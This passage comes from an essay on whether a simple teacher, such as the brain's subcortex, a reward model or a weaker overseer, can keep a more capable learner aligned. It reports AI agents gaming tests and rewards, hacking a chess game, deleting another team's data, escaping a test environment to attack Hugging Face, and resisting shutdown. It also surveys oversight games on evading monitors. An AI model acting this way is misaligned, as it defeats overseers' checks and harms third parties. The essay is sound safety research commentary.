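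Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, replied that liking ice cream is not a failure of reward learning. A person eats ice cream, the brain produces a reward, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again, which is how reward is supposed to work. Anyone who had seen which actions brought the reward could have predicted the result. Modern people learned to like ice cream by eating it as they grew up, not by misapplying a taste for gazelle learned on the savannah. Pope adds that evolution couldn't reward people for pursuing genetic fitness itself, because ancestral humans had no concept of it.

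One critic asked whether Pope's advice was simply to use the right reward. Pope replied that he was only denying that ice cream illustrates the danger Yudkowsky had in mind, not proposing anything. The critic's stronger objection was that in the ancestral environment, a liking for nourishing food and a liking for anything sweet and fatty led to the same meals, so selection could not favour the first over the second. A second critic pointed out that once an AI is deployed, its developers no longer choose each reward. They have chosen only the mechanism that produces rewards, so they are in the same position as evolution.

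Pope is right about the learner, because ice cream fully achieves what the tongue's signal rewards. But his critics are right about the reward, because the signal evolved to secure energy, and ice cream serves that purpose only when the eater needs it. Ice cream contains real energy, unlike diet cola, so it helps a starving man, but it fails a man who has just had a large dinner. Contraception is a better example for Yudkowsky because it prevents reproduction whoever uses it.

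Another standard is what the whole person wants, which is not the same as what the cortex wants. Many people experience hunger as an urge and their plans as their real self, but Byrnes argues in *Big picture of motivation* that this feeling doesn't match the division between his two subsystems, and that the plans rest on innate drives too. In his view, the plans have an advantage because planning to restrain oneself requires thinking about oneself, which tends to bring to mind how one looks to others, and with it pride. A man who locks away his ice cream therefore usually does so for a goal he is proud of. His wishes may still change by the evening, so the verdicts below are based on what people would endorse after thinking it over.

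| Case | What the signal rewards | What it evolved to secure | What the whole person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-fed man eats ice cream | Served: he gets sweetness and fat | Not served: he gets energy he doesn't need | Served, unless he had decided against it |
| A couple use a condom | Served: they get sexual pleasure | Not served: they don't conceive | Served: they want sex without a child |
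| A woman with obesity takes semaglutide | Not served: she eats less, and the drug quiets her hunger | Served: she still has enough energy | Served: she would like to want less food |
| A prisoner starves for a cause | Not served: he refuses food | Not served: his body runs out of energy | Served, if he still stands by the strike |

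## Whether service lasts as the gap in ability grows

The conclusions about ice cream, condoms and semaglutide apply to human brains as they are now. AI systems, however, become more capable every few months, while the people who train them stay much the same. Even if the cortex serves the subcortex today, developers need to know whether a far more capable learner would still serve a teacher as simple as the subcortex.

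Nobody can enlarge a person's cortex to test whether it would keep serving the subcortex. Comparing species gives a rough substitute. Experiments on AI give a better one, since researchers can choose how capable the learner and the teacher are.

### Brain proportions across species

The telencephalon consists mostly of the cortex and the striatum. Byrnes gives its share of total brain volume as 22% in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in some parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. A frog therefore has about 0.3 units of telencephalon for each unit of other brain tissue, a chimpanzee 3.8 and a human 6.7.

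Byrnes uses these figures to argue that flexible, intelligent behaviour requires a very large learner, and they fit that claim well. They are much weaker evidence about how faithfully the learner serves its teacher. The tissue outside the telencephalon includes the cerebellum, which also learns, so the ratio doesn't compare learner with teacher. Nobody has measured whether a frog's brain serves its drives more faithfully than a parrot's. Living species are also a biased sample, because a lineage whose cortex regularly overrode its hunger or sex drive would have left few descendants.

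Brain proportions are a poor measure of the gap in ability. Humans have the highest ratio in the list and are also the ones who take the contraceptive pill and drink diet cola, which could mean service breaks down once the learner is large enough. But people invented both with brains that have hardly changed in 100,000 years.

In 2020 Byrnes doubted that humans and animals are strong evidence either way on whether engineers could get a neocortex-like system to seek goals chosen in advance. His best example of reliability was language. He believes that a circuit below the cortex marks human speech as important, and almost every child then learns to talk. But talking also gets a child most of the other things it wants, so this drive rarely conflicts with the child's other drives.

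### The case for a matched critic

The reader who asked Byrnes how a brainstem could supervise a much smarter system was thinking of generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces fake photographs, and another, the critic, classifies photographs as real or fake. Training goes well only while the two are roughly equal in ability. If the generator gets far ahead, the critic mistakes every fake for a real photograph, and the generator gets no useful feedback on how to improve. In Byrnes's model, the learning subsystem takes up more than nine-tenths of the brain, while the design of the steering subsystem has to fit in the genome. By analogy, the reader expected people to find odd flaws in their innate reward circuits through learning alone, without drugs.

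People seem to do this much less than the analogy predicts, and the reader suggested some reasons. Thought assessors belong to the learning subsystem, so the part of the critic that recognises concepts improves along with the cortex. Evolution has had a long time to remove flaws, although much of the growth of the human cortex happened in the last few million years. A crude critic can also work well if nothing tries hard to fool it. A toy spider on a string may set off the brainstem's detector, but real spiders don't study the detector and change themselves to fool it.

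A critic also needs less ability than the analogy implies, because it only has to be hard to fool about the thing it measures. The gut can't plan a meal, but it can detect glucose after one, and being better at planning doesn't help anyone change that result by argument. A better planner can, however, bring about situations in which the measurement is wrong, for example by making a kind of glucose in a laboratory that the body can't burn. Service should therefore last as long as the critic's measurements stay accurate in every situation the learner can bring about, but a more capable learner can bring about more situations.

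In 2020, Byrnes agreed completely with a commenter who had written that if the neocortex became much stronger, it could probably deceive or circumvent the subcortex to get more reward or avoid being corrected. He wrote that without careful effort, the neocortex-like part of an AI would at some point become "clever enough to undermine the subcortex part", and whatever values it had by then would be locked in.

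He saw two reasons for hope. The teacher in an AI doesn't have to be simple, since developers could use many copies of a weaker AI, run them faster, and give them tools for inspecting the stronger one. Developers could also try to give the learner, from the start, a motivation not to undermine its teacher. He wasn't confident that either would work. He later insisted that the two subsystems aren't agents, but that doesn't remove the worry.

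### The Goodhart effect as a curve

The Goodhart effect is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target when somebody optimises it hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models trained to score well on an imperfect reward model. Companies train reward models to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. Human choices are expensive, so they used a large reward model's choices instead to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Then they trained a language model to score well on a small reward model, and scored its answers with the large one.

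The true reward, as the large judge scored it, followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from the ones it gave before this training. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α reflects how fast true reward rises at first, and β how fast the small judge's errors offset that rise.

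If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward is 4.2 at d = 10. It peaks at about 5 near d = 20, falls to 3.1 by d = 40 and returns to zero near d = 55, where the answers are no better than before training. Further training makes them worse. The small judge's score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

The decline occurs because the model's answers move outside the range the judge learned from. For example, a judge may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are usually better. A model optimized for the judge's ratings will then write longer and longer answers, well past the length at which extra words help.

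Gao and colleagues varied the size of the judge and the learner separately. Larger judges had a smaller β. With β at 0.2, true reward peaks at about 11 near d = 55, where it would have fallen back to zero with β at 0.25. Making the learner larger mattered much less. Learners with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance, and the small judge overrated them by almost the same amount. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable learner automatically exploits its judge more. But it comes from only two sizes of learner, and Gao and colleagues warned that neither could manipulate a judge deliberately. They thought the curve might break down for models that could.

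Later work found that larger judges are not always harder to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs that contained a good answer and one doctored to exploit a judge's weaknesses. On average, the models preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack. Size helps when judges are otherwise alike, as Gao's were, but real judges also differ in their training.

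People can also correct a judge as they go, by collecting fresh choices and retraining it. If they do this k times, Gao's formula gains a term, βd ln k. In the first example, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 20 from 5 to 12, provided that each new judge is as good for the new answers as the first was for the old ones. The brain seems to do something similar when repeated sham drinking stops relieving thirst.

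How far a model can safely go also depends on how much its teacher has told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the true gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and K is d². Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the best possible gain by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter judge stood in for people.

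This limit applies however the learner uses the comparisons, but the proof assumes that the learner starts with no information about which answers are good. A model trained on much of the internet already has a lot of information about what people want, so the result is less discouraging for simple teachers than it would otherwise be.

### Weak models training stronger ones

Sutskever had helped to study this possibility two years before he told Patel that social desires puzzled him. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), he and others at OpenAI tested how well a weak model could train a much stronger one. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on only those labels, which included mistakes. To find the best the large model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct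 answers.

They scored each pair by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (student's best − teacher)

If a teacher gets 60% right and the student it trains gets 70% right but could have reached 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that only copied its teacher would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

Student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that taught them. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when trained by a model at the level of GPT-2. The largest student recovered only about 25% of the gap with the smallest teacher, but this rose to nearly 80% when Burns and his co-authors also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller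 ones, so a wider gap in ability did no harm on these tasks and sometimes helped.

Students did worse on other tasks. In chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the performance gap, and the share recovered fell as the student grew. In predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment, students recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much more capable than the teacher, it often improved early in training and then got worse as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Having each model train a slightly larger one helped in chess, but it did little for language tasks and nothing for predicting human preferences.

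A student can beat its teacher because it already has most of the knowledge, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the effect to complementary knowledge. A student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by training on the labels of a teacher that is 70% accurate, if each has knowledge the other lacks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed models through hundreds of stages of their initial training on text. The ability to outdo a weak teacher was absent at first and appeared fairly suddenly. This resembles Byrnes's account of the cortex, which learns about the world by prediction and needs the steering subsystem only to mark some of what it has learned as worth pursuing.

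Yao and his co-authors also proved, however, that under their assumptions a student improves at first and then stops at a level set by its teacher's consistent errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which too many teacher-labelled examples eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher. With enough examples, the student learns to imitate the teacher's mistakes as well.

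The best recent results come from ignoring the teacher when it is likely to be wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that uses the teacher's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct. Students trained only on the trusted labels did almost as well as students trained on correct answers, and each could then teach a stronger student. This is a large improvement on the 2023 results, but training the predictor requires cases where somebody knows the right answer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) raises a related problem for models that judge human preferences, since a student's gains on familiar kinds of preference may disappear on unfamiliar ones.

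In all of these experiments, the student learns to match labels and gets no reward for fooling its teacher. The experiments therefore show how a capable learner handles a teacher's honest mistakes, but not whether it would exploit the teacher if it had a reason to. Burns and his co-authors added that their students had been trained on text by people who were already good at the tasks, which may make this knowledge easier to bring out than knowledge no human has.

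### Oversight as a contest

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite extreme, in which the more capable system is trying to win. They had language models play four games in which one side oversaw and the other resisted. They rated each model's general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. From the results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it.

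| Game | The overseer's job | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Success generally fell further as the gap in ability widened.

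In most of the debates, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters were no more persuasive, which suggests that oversight could improve as models do. But in the coding game, more capable attackers succeeded more often because more of their harmful changes worked, although they were no better at hiding them.

Engels and his co-authors also worked out when oversight in steps helps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. Suppose the overseer is 500 points better at the game than a resisting model of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill. Against a system that is 1,000 points more capable, the overseer is 500 points behind and succeeds about 5% of the time. With five steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 300 points ahead and has an 85% chance of success. All five must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.85⁵, or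 about 44%. But if resisting is easier than overseeing at equal ability, a single step is best, because each extra step adds another chance to fail.

These figures are too pessimistic for a learner that isn't trying to defeat its overseer, since the researchers told the models to resist. They may be too optimistic in another respect, because the calculation treats each step as independent. An overseer that misses something in one model might pass the same blind spot on to the next.

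The brain's situation is somewhere between these experiments and those of Burns. The cortex learns to repeat whatever brings reward, unlike a student copying labels, but it isn't playing against the hypothalamus. AI agents trained by reinforcement learning are in much the same position, and researchers can count how often the agents cheat.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker uses 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another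 team was using.

A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the share of runs in which different models cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Both of Anthropic's leading models cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Some of the most capable models available are therefore among those that cheat least, which is strong evidence that great ability doesn't force a model to exploit the measures used to judge it.

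Other studies had similar results. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and then ran hidden tests on the same software. Weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the strong ones did much better on the hidden ones, so more of their success was real. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models cheated less, and that better-designed rewards reduced cheating further. Even so, the largest model cheated about 12% of the time under the best conditions, and no model in *SpecBench* did as well on the hidden tests as on the visible ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), an older study of training without a separate judge, found that smaller models relied more on crude features such as length.

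There is also evidence that ability makes cheating possible. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated 8% of the time after training, while models with 7 to 8 billion cheated 45–50% of the time. The larger models had learned to predict what the automatic evaluator would accept, and the small one mostly hadn't. The research group Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of runs, and its more capable successor o3 hacked it in 88%.

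Task difficulty probably explains part of this disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models cheated more as tasks got harder. A more capable model can do more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat on them. But people give more capable models harder work, and o3 had no honest way to win. If difficulty is part of the explanation, cheating could fall on every existing test but stay constant in actual use.

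Training also affects how often a model cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that every model it analysed tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks at least some of the time. A Chinese report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the five models' rates, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training largely determine how much it cheats. Gray Swan's results fit this conclusion. It tested two of Google's newest models within a week of each other in November, and one cheated in 8.0% of runs and the other in 18.6%.

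More ability seems to give a model more ways to cheat but less need to, and training strongly affects which effect is larger. This is more encouraging than Byrnes's 2020 prediction but doesn't refute it, because he was describing what would happen without careful effort, and the developers with the lowest rates of cheating have worked hard on the problem. They can also change how they train their next model once they see how the last one cheated. The hypothalamus can't make that kind of change, and evolution needs many generations to make one.

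*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic, calling reward hacking a structural consequence of having capable models optimise imperfect measures. Gray Swan's figures show that reward hacking can be rare, but not that it can be eliminated.

Rare cheating can still become more harmful. AISI points out that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one AISI test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert. InternetUA describes a worse case from July, in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for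 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judged that the main uncertainty about reward hacking was whether models would do it outside artificial conditions. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to that question because it began in a test but reached a real company.

Cheating can also spread between models, which has no parallel inside a single brain. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record showed that it had been rejected. A low rate of cheating in one agent working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a large team.

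All these rates count only detected cheating. AISI calls its own figures lower bounds. When it asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) warns that punishing a model when it is caught cheating may teach it to cheat more subtly, which would be hard to tell from real improvement. Testers could check for subtler cheating by planting cheats of known subtlety, measuring how many their monitors miss, and repeating the test with each new generation of models.

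## What AI alignment proposals take from the brain

AI testers can plant examples of cheating to find out what their monitors miss, but the hypothalamus can't test itself this way. Most people still eat when hungry and sleep when tired. Other features of the brain and body may make up for the simplicity of the hypothalamus as a training system, so a proposal that copies the hypothalamus without those features could fail.

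### Five features that may keep the cortex in line

The cortex and the brainstem share one body. If the brainstem stops driving the lungs, the cortex dies within minutes, so a person with any plans for the future usually has a reason to keep both alive. AI does not share a body with people. For now it depends on them to run power stations, make chips and replace broken machines, but that dependence would end if machines could do the work. Developers could create a new dependence, for example with software that stops unless somebody renews a key every day. But if a system's goals required it to keep running, it would then have a reason to obtain the key itself.

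Reward also continues for life, so a taste acquired in childhood can still be corrected decades later. Marblestone wrote in Asterisk that no current AI learned fully continuously, because its knowledge was fixed once training ended. Developers could change this, and Sutskever thinks they should. He described superintelligence to Patel as something like an eager 15-year-old who learns to be a doctor or a programmer on the job. But a lifelong reward would keep changing the AI after developers had stopped choosing what it learns from, so it is a safeguard only if the reward is right. In *Two paths forward*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes compares such an AI to children who move to a distant city and take up whatever habits suit them there, whether their parents like it or not.

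The subcortex has its own sensors. The gut detects glucose whatever the cortex believes about the drink. People can likewise check for themselves whether a bridge stands up or a drug works, but for most of what a capable AI does, they rely on logs, other AI systems and the AI's own account. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, could give them a better sensor. Byrnes supports that research but warns against relying on it in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. Some learned knowledge, such as the tricks of a charismatic salesperson, may be impossible to spell out. Even if researchers could understand any one concept in a brain-like AI, the AI would have millions of them, and they would keep changing as it learned. A firm that kept pausing its AI to inspect it might also lose business to a careless competitor.

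The hypothalamus and brainstem can affect the cortex regardless of what a person has decided. For example, they keep it awake, and people who lose one small group of hypothalamic neurons develop narcolepsy and fall asleep during the day even when they plan to stay awake. People have a similar power over AI that runs on their own servers, since they can slow it down, revoke its passwords or switch it off. They would lose that power over any copy that escaped those servers. The cortex can't leave the body, but software can run on any suitable machine, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had already broken out of the environment meant to contain them.

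Finally, every living person descends from animals whose brains kept them alive long enough to reproduce, and AI has no such history. Developers select among versions of a model much faster than evolution could, but they select for what their tests measure and their customers buy. Evolution selected brains in the same world where they had to work. When a brain failed, the animal died, usually without endangering its whole species. Nobody can safely use this kind of trial and error on an AI whose failure might harm everyone at once.

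None of these features guarantees service. The hunger strikers in the Maze Prison had all five.

### Byrnes's two kinds of designed AI

Byrnes expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything human minds can do, will eventually learn roughly the way the brain does. Its code would then include a reward function, which would play the role of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Two paths forward* he describes two ways to use it.

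In what he calls controlled AGI, the designers decide what the system should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. They then use rewards, interpretability and other tools to make it try. In social-instinct AGI, the designers work out which innate circuits lead people to be kind to one another and install something similar in the AI. They rely on the goals that develop from those circuits rather than choosing the goals directly.

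Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both controlled AGI and AGI with human-like social instincts, because nobody knows whether either is possible and the methods could support each other. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, since kind people exist but nature has no example of a controlled AGI. Designers would presumably leave out some human instincts, such as rage, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. He thinks the circuit behind schadenfreude is separate from the one behind compassion for friends, so designers could weaken the first and strengthen the second. However, he expects side effects and suspects that some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

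Byrnes raises the main objection himself. No AGI will be like a human in every respect, so people's behaviour is imperfect evidence of what one would do. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Researchers might understand only a fifth of the relevant circuitry and hope that fifth accounts for most of people's social behaviour. The AI could also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones, and Byrnes doesn't know how that would affect its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people. He cites the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, good, and William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor and of whom he thinks poorly.

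Designers would therefore need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes says nobody has written one. A good upbringing can't replace that theory. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees as members of the family, and the animals have often maimed someone. Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably work for an AI that already had human social instincts, but it would be slow. A simulated brain running a thousand times faster than a real one could live through twenty years in about a week. If it also needed thousands of hours of conversation at human speed, that would take far longer than the rest of its training, and teams that skipped it would get ahead. He suggests that the AI could instead watch sped-up videos in which people have labelled the characters worth admiring.

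Judged by the five features, social-instinct AI borrows some of the results of selection, since designers would copy circuits that evolution tested. But evolution tested them in human bodies with human-sized cortices, so there is little evidence of how they would work outside that range.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

A reward function takes very little code but has a large effect on what a program learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns board games by getting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, the program becomes very good at losing. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it.

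Choosing the reward is difficult because code can penalise only what it detects. In practice, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught lying, which could train an AI to lie better. Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and its results "behaviourist". In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he predicts that such rewards will eventually produce AI that acts docile while looking for chances to do something terrible.

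He thinks human social drives avoid this because they also respond to thoughts. A man who could cheat an absent friend without risk may still feel bad as soon as he pictures the friend finding out. The penalty comes while he is still only considering the plan.

Byrnes proposes an explanation for why the man doesn't gradually learn that he can hurt absent people without consequences for himself. On this account, the brain has a learned detector for other people, which learns only when innate cues such as a face or a voice confirm that somebody is there. When the man is alone, the detector still responds to thoughts of his friend, but its learning rate is zero, so nothing he does in private can weaken that response. AI designers could similarly try a circuit that detects signs of harm in an AI's plans and learns only from cases that people have checked.

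Such a circuit would give the teacher a better sensor, but the AI would get more reward for plans that the circuit classified as harmless than for plans that were harmless. Byrnes describes the difficulty as a choice between two dangers. If the AI's desires keep adjusting to the reward, they come to fit the reward's mistakes too, and the AI might eventually kidnap people's families to get good feedback from those people. If the designers stop the adjustment early, the AI keeps whatever mistaken desires it had at that point. Pausing the updates only in certain situations, as he thinks the brain does, might help with both dangers, but he says he has no elegant solution.

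Byrnes also treats today's large language models (LLMs) as a separate case, because he thinks they get most of their ability from imitating human writing. In his view, this makes them follow instructions fairly sensibly, a benefit that won't carry over to AI that learns mainly from reward. One of his readers replied that much of the alignment of LLMs already comes from reward, and that this share is growing. Sutskever's remarks to Patel support the reader, since he had heard that developers were by then using more computing power for reward learning than for initial training. If so, Byrnes's warning about penalties for lying already applies to the AI that people use. The best current agents cheat in less than 1% of Gray Swan's test runs, which doesn't suggest that behaviourist rewards are doomed, but Byrnes's prediction concerns cheating that a test would miss.

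### Marblestone's case for brain maps

Marblestone wants neuroscientists to find the reward functions that evolution produced. He argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored the signals that determine what a network learns. He adds that evolution could not have relied on a single reward for surviving or having children, because that reward would come far too late to teach a young animal anything.

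Laughter is an example of what a map of the brain's steering circuits might reveal. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus make an animal laugh when it detects mild signs of danger, such as a playmate's paw, but has no other reason to think it is in serious trouble. Researchers have found circuits for this in tickled rats. An engineer could program a rule that simple, and a learning system could extend it to jokes, as people do. Other laboratories have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and send the animal looking for company. Marblestone proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to see which differences in wiring go with which differences in behaviour.

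He acknowledges that Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety if LLMs can become generally intelligent without continuous learning or a built-in model of the world. He also acknowledges that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not show how to steer a superintelligence, but he replies that researchers need only learn how the brain trains its learning system from within, without copying it exactly.

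That seems to justify doing the research, but not relying on it. The mapping would take years, and powerful AI may be built before it is finished. A reward system copied from the brain would also have the brain's weaknesses. Evolution's reward functions make people kind some of the time, but the same people also hold grudges and smoke.

### LeCun's hard-wired objectives

Yann LeCun has proposed building an AI's drives in from the start. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a "cost" module that calculates how much discomfort the AI is in. One part, the intrinsic cost, measures current discomfort, and training cannot change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. The AI uses a model of the world to predict the results of different sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

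Suppose a kitchen robot is chopping carrots when a child runs in. The robot's intrinsic cost is high whenever a moving blade is near a person. Its critic has learned that footsteps in the hall usually come a second or two before this cost rises, so it predicts a high cost for continuing to chop, and the robot puts down the knife before the child reaches the table.

LeCun compares such objectives to animal instincts. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considers two essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over. LeCun (2024) told a Harvard audience that the goal is machines that reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop AI built around world models (Brown University, 2026).

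Byrnes agrees with much of LeCun's architecture, which is close to Byrnes's own picture of the brain, but doesn't think it solves alignment. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he notes that LeCun's paper lists hunger, pain and curiosity among the possible drives. A robot with a drive to avoid a flat battery has a reason to get control of the charger if it realises that people might not recharge it. Removing those three drives wouldn't be enough, because almost any strong goal gives an AI some reason to stay switched on and gather resources.

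Byrnes also thinks LeCun's empathy drive is too vague to build. LeCun suggests making it pleasant for the AI to see joy in nearby humans, be with them and receive their praise. Byrnes imagines that engineers might pay people to score thousands of video frames for joy, company, praise and pain, train a network on the scores, and then freeze it inside the cost module. An AI that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin drips could get a perfect score from this network, since the people would be cheerful, close by and grateful. Byrnes argues that a capable planner searches for unusual actions, and that a frozen network is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. He doesn't claim that an AI would necessarily drug people in this way.

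A commenter on that post argued that LeCun's cost module would get its information from the AI's world model rather than raw video, so it could respond to the concept of a happy person instead of a pattern of pixels. Byrnes asked how this would work, since the concepts keep changing as the AI learns while the cost module has to stay the same. In the brain, thought assessors are supposed to solve this problem by learning to translate between the changing concepts and the part that stays fixed. LeCun's critic might do some of this translation, but only if the intrinsic cost gets some reliable facts to train it on.

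LeCun's design departs most from the brain in how its intrinsic cost gets information. The subcortex has separate sensors, whereas the intrinsic cost depends on the AI's own perception module or on its predictions. A mistake in the AI's perception would therefore also distort the cost signal that trains it. Engineers could fix this by wiring some sensors straight to the cost module, which would be easy for detecting heat or a low battery but much harder for detecting submission or joy.

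LeCun usually answers safety worries by saying that engineers will improve AI step by step, as they did with aircraft. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and says that getting AI slightly wrong might hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. Byrnes responds that a plan for powerful AI is more like a plan to breed a new intelligent species. If nobody knew how to make such a species care about people, he would stop the project until someone did.

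LeCun's comparison depends on designers being able to replace evolution's long selection with a shorter one of their own. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, which exposed the faults. The same method should work well for AI mistakes that people notice and survive, but it offers much less protection against a system that behaves well until it has the chance to do otherwise. LeCun doesn't seem to expect such a system. In LeCun and Manyika (2026, in *Learning Abstractions*), he predicts that AI systems will work like a staff of research assistants, some of them smarter than the scientists they work for, and that "we will still be their boss". He assumes that the submission objective works, which is the point in dispute.

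### AI as a third layer

Musk and Sutskever suggest joining AI to the human mind instead of training it to behave well from outside. Musk told Fridman that people already have a third layer in their phones and laptops, and that it serves the limbic system as the cortex does, citing the vast amount of computing that goes into dating apps. He thinks AI might keep humans as a "source of will", with the limbic system's drives setting the purpose and the cortex and the digital layer carrying it out.

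Elon Musk thinks the weak point in the connection between people and AI is its speed. He says a person communicates less than one bit of information a second, averaged over a day, while an AI could communicate at terabits a second. Even a friendly AI, he says, might get bored waiting, because dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". His company Neuralink, which implants electrodes in people's brains, aims to make that connection faster.

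Hunger carries very little information, but it can reorganise someone's whole afternoon because the cortex learned to care about it. Speed therefore doesn't seem to be what keeps the cortex working for the drives, and a faster connection wouldn't make an AI care about anything. It also wouldn't close the gap in speed. Musk hopes that implants might reach a megabit a second within about five years, which would still be a million times slower than a terabit a second. A fast connection also runs both ways, so an AI trying to change what people want would have a much more direct way to do it.

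Musk could answer that a source of will doesn't have to be fast. The proposal then depends on the AI treating the human as its source of will, and he doesn't explain how to ensure that. An AI that only tried to make the limbic system happy, as he suggests it might, could use drugs or electrodes, which few people would choose on reflection.

Sutskever's version addresses a different worry. He told Patel that in the long run everyone might have an AI that earns money for them and argues for their interests in politics. It would occasionally send its owner a short report, and the owner would say "Great, keep it up." He called this precarious because the person no longer takes part in anything. His solution, which he twice said he doesn't like, is for people to become part AI through a much better Neuralink. They would then understand whatever the AI understood.

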